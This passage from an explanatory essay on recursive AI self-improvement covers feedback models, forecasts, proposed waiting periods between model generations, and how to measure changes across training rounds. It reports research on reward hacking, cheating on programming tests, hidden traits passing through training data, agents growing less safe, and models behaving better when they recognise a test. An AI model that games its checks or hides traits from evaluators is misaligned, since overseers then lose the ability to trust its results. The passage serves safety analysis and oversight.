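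Several laboratories can together push R above 1 even when none does so alone. Suppose each of three laboratories has an R of 0.8 from its own work and gains 0.15 from each of the other two. The group's R is then 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.1. In Burtsev's scenario of open exchange, ASI follows AGI after 2.8 years, versus 6.1 years with closed laboratories, even though the open group puts in 20% less research effort.

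### How much depends on Burtsev's assumptions?

Burtsev acknowledges that nobody has measured a, the growth of χ or the rate at which research gets harder. The dates therefore illustrate the equation and are not forecasts. Some of the other choices also matter a lot:

- The two fastest scenarios start with R at 1.5 and 3.75, so they assume that AI development is already amplifying itself. Only the weak scenario shows a crossing from below 1 to above it.
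- The 24 years to AGI without feedback come from surveys of experts. Those experts presumably expected AI to help with research, in which case the scenarios count some of the feedback twice.
- The fixed maximum of 1 forces R towards zero as capability approaches it, so an endless runaway is impossible in these scenarios. Burtsev notes that a scientific breakthrough could raise the maximum and start another period of amplification.
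- The share χ only rises in the four scenarios. Burtsev says that human review and limited capacity for experiments could become bottlenecks as AI produces more work, and χ would then fall.

A self-training loop is one possible source of feedback in this picture. It could raise a or χ if it makes a model better at writing and testing research code, but compounding gains in school mathematics might not raise either.

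### Does self-improvement require a model of oneself?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conjecture a different kind of threshold. They start from an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build other machines. He proposed that machines below a critical level of complexity build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves.

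Zhang and colleagues suggest that the equivalent for AI is introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operation. Stephen Kleene proved that for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Zhang and colleagues apply this theorem to a transformation that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the program. Some program therefore does all this to itself and outputs a new program, which can repeat the process.

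They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it starts with this structure. Even then, it may not improve, since it could evaluate itself badly. They have no numerical measure of how close a model is to the threshold, but they find that current language models have only partial self-knowledge.

Kleene's theorem shows that such programs can exist, but it doesn't show that lasting improvement needs them. AlphaProof improved over a long training run without simulating itself, because a separate training program changed its weights. Zhang and colleagues could reply that this was not autonomous self-improvement. But a laboratory could still have a research runaway in which AI systems, people and training software each do part of the work, so the conjecture gives little reassurance that such a runaway is far off.

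### Opposing forecasts

Patel has since come to expect much faster progress. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

AI already speeds up AI development. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

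Patel's other main reason is recent progress in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, without those abilities. AI research may need them even less, because companies mainly want methods that work, and many advances combine existing ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier.

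METR's result is good evidence that AI is speeding up research, but it doesn't show that R is above 1. To show that, we would need to know how much each gain in capability raises later productivity, and how much harder research is getting. The comparison with mathematics also has a weak point, since checking a proof by computer takes far fewer resources than testing a new method on a large model. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also grants that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work.

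Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued the opposing case on November 27 in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil doubts that AI can keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed amount of computing and real-world data. A rapid explosion requires this feedback to continue through many tenfold improvements before it runs out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect that and puts the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

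The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and he expects current weaknesses, such as the need for large amounts of data, to fade as research accelerates. In Burtsev's terms, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon rising difficulty will overtake the feedback if computing power is fixed. Neither has a direct measurement of this. But they agree that even the lower probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

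The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will lead to an explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, but they deliver products only moderately faster, and the benefits to users are unclear. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, so they would remain a bottleneck. The experience of these software teams is a good reason not to equate more AI-written code with faster research. METR's finding points the other way, but it covers well-scoped tasks, the kind Narayanan expects AI to take over.

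*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a more alarming forecast. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment catch up.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

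Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the feedback but opposes a general pause in development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes laws on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on self-improvement.

Under the proposed limit on self-improvement, a company that develops a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait only 14 days for now. The company also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

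Burtsev's model helps show what a wait could do. It lengthens the delay τ before an improvement returns as faster research, but it leaves R unchanged. When R is above 1, a small gain can grow at a rate of at most

ln(R) / τ

With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the gain doubles about every 10 months at the fastest. If the wait adds fully to the delay, a 14-day wait raises the doubling time to 11 months, and a 75-day wait raises it to about 14.5 months. The gain still grows, but people have more time to notice problems and respond.

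In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes waiting periods but considers this one too short. Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, used the group's forecasting model to estimate the median delay from each measure.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
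| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because making superintelligence safe may take many years.

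David Sacks, a White House adviser, objects for a different reason. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that in September Sacks argued that companies' liability for harmful products, rather than government approval, should keep AI in check. Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it can't ensure safety on its own. That seems right for a runaway loop, since a court can award damages only after the harm has happened.

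In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei about liability but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also encourages other companies to race.

A waiting period would also need a clear definition of a new model. Many self-training loops update the model after every batch, so a company could make a large improvement through hundreds of small updates, none of which produces a significantly better model. Regulators could measure progress from the last version that passed its tests and require a wait whenever the total gain exceeds a set limit.

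### Can unwanted traits pass from round to round?

A delay helps only if overseers can find out what has changed, and reading the training data may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

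The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. Cloud and colleagues prove that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on one model's output can't move the other away from it. This is worrying for self-training, where the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it usually share a starting point. Restarting from the base model each round, as Singh and colleagues did, doesn't obviously help, because the owl experiment also trained a fresh copy of the original. However, the main experiments tested a single transfer of a deliberately planted trait, so they don't show whether traits grow or fade over many rounds.

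Training may also reinforce a model's tendency to exploit rewards even when a verifier rejects every dishonest solution. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner prompted a model to cheat on programming tests, but kept only the solutions that did not cheat. After they trained the model on these solutions without the prompt to cheat, it cheated more often than before.

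*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by Shao, Ren and colleagues, studied agents that improve through their own experience. Models trained on self-generated data, including some trained with Absolute Zero, generally became less safe, for example by refusing fewer harmful requests. Agents can also change without training. For example, a customer service agent that remembers which actions earned good ratings may start offering refunds nobody asked for.

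If the verifier accepts cheating, cheating can spread quickly. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts cheat and always pass, while honest attempts pass half the time. Cheating then makes up about 2% of the accepted solutions. If the next model copies these proportions and gets new problems on which honest attempts again pass half the time, the odds of cheating double every round. After seven rounds, 56% of attempts cheat. A curriculum that keeps problems at medium difficulty is good for learning, but it also preserves cheating's advantage.

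### What to measure between rounds

Yang and colleagues recommend separately evaluating the model's ability, the accuracy of its feedback and the quality of its training problems. Otherwise the parts of a loop can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stagnates or falls. Average scores can be late to reveal a failure, as happened with Pu and colleagues' leaky filter.

Held-out problems measure ability as long as neither the solver nor the proposer can train on them, but a small test can miss a slow decline. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a one-point loss in a single round would look like chance. After ten such rounds, comparing the latest model with the original would clearly show the loss, but comparing it with the previous round's model might not. Developers should therefore make both comparisons.

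To check the feedback, a person or a program can examine a random sample of accepted solutions. If 2% of them cheat, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. This holds whether the loop accepted ten thousand solutions or ten million, so the number of checks doesn't need to grow with the loop. The checker should be independent of both the model and the original verifier, because that verifier has already accepted these solutions.

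Developers need to measure variety separately. On a fixed set of problems, they can track pass@k at large k and count distinct correct methods and final answers, rather than differences in wording. In a loop that generates its own problems, they should also track the range of problem types and the share of problems that independent checks find valid.

Behavioural tests look for traits that a model can have even when its answers are correct. For example, testers can give every version of the model the same harmful requests, or programming tasks with an obvious way to cheat, and record how often each one refuses or cheats. The owl experiment shows why such tests are needed, because a reader could not have detected the change from the numbers. But these tests find only the traits that someone thought to look for, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

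Overseers can keep up with the number of rounds by automating most of these measurements and stopping the loop at fixed points for human review. It is harder to keep up as the tasks become more difficult. Yang and colleagues note that when tasks reach or exceed expert level, people may need help from models to find errors, and the check is then only as independent as the model that helps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study systems with a fixed outside standard and people who audit the results. They found that the field's most neglected area is measurement good enough to guide government decisions.
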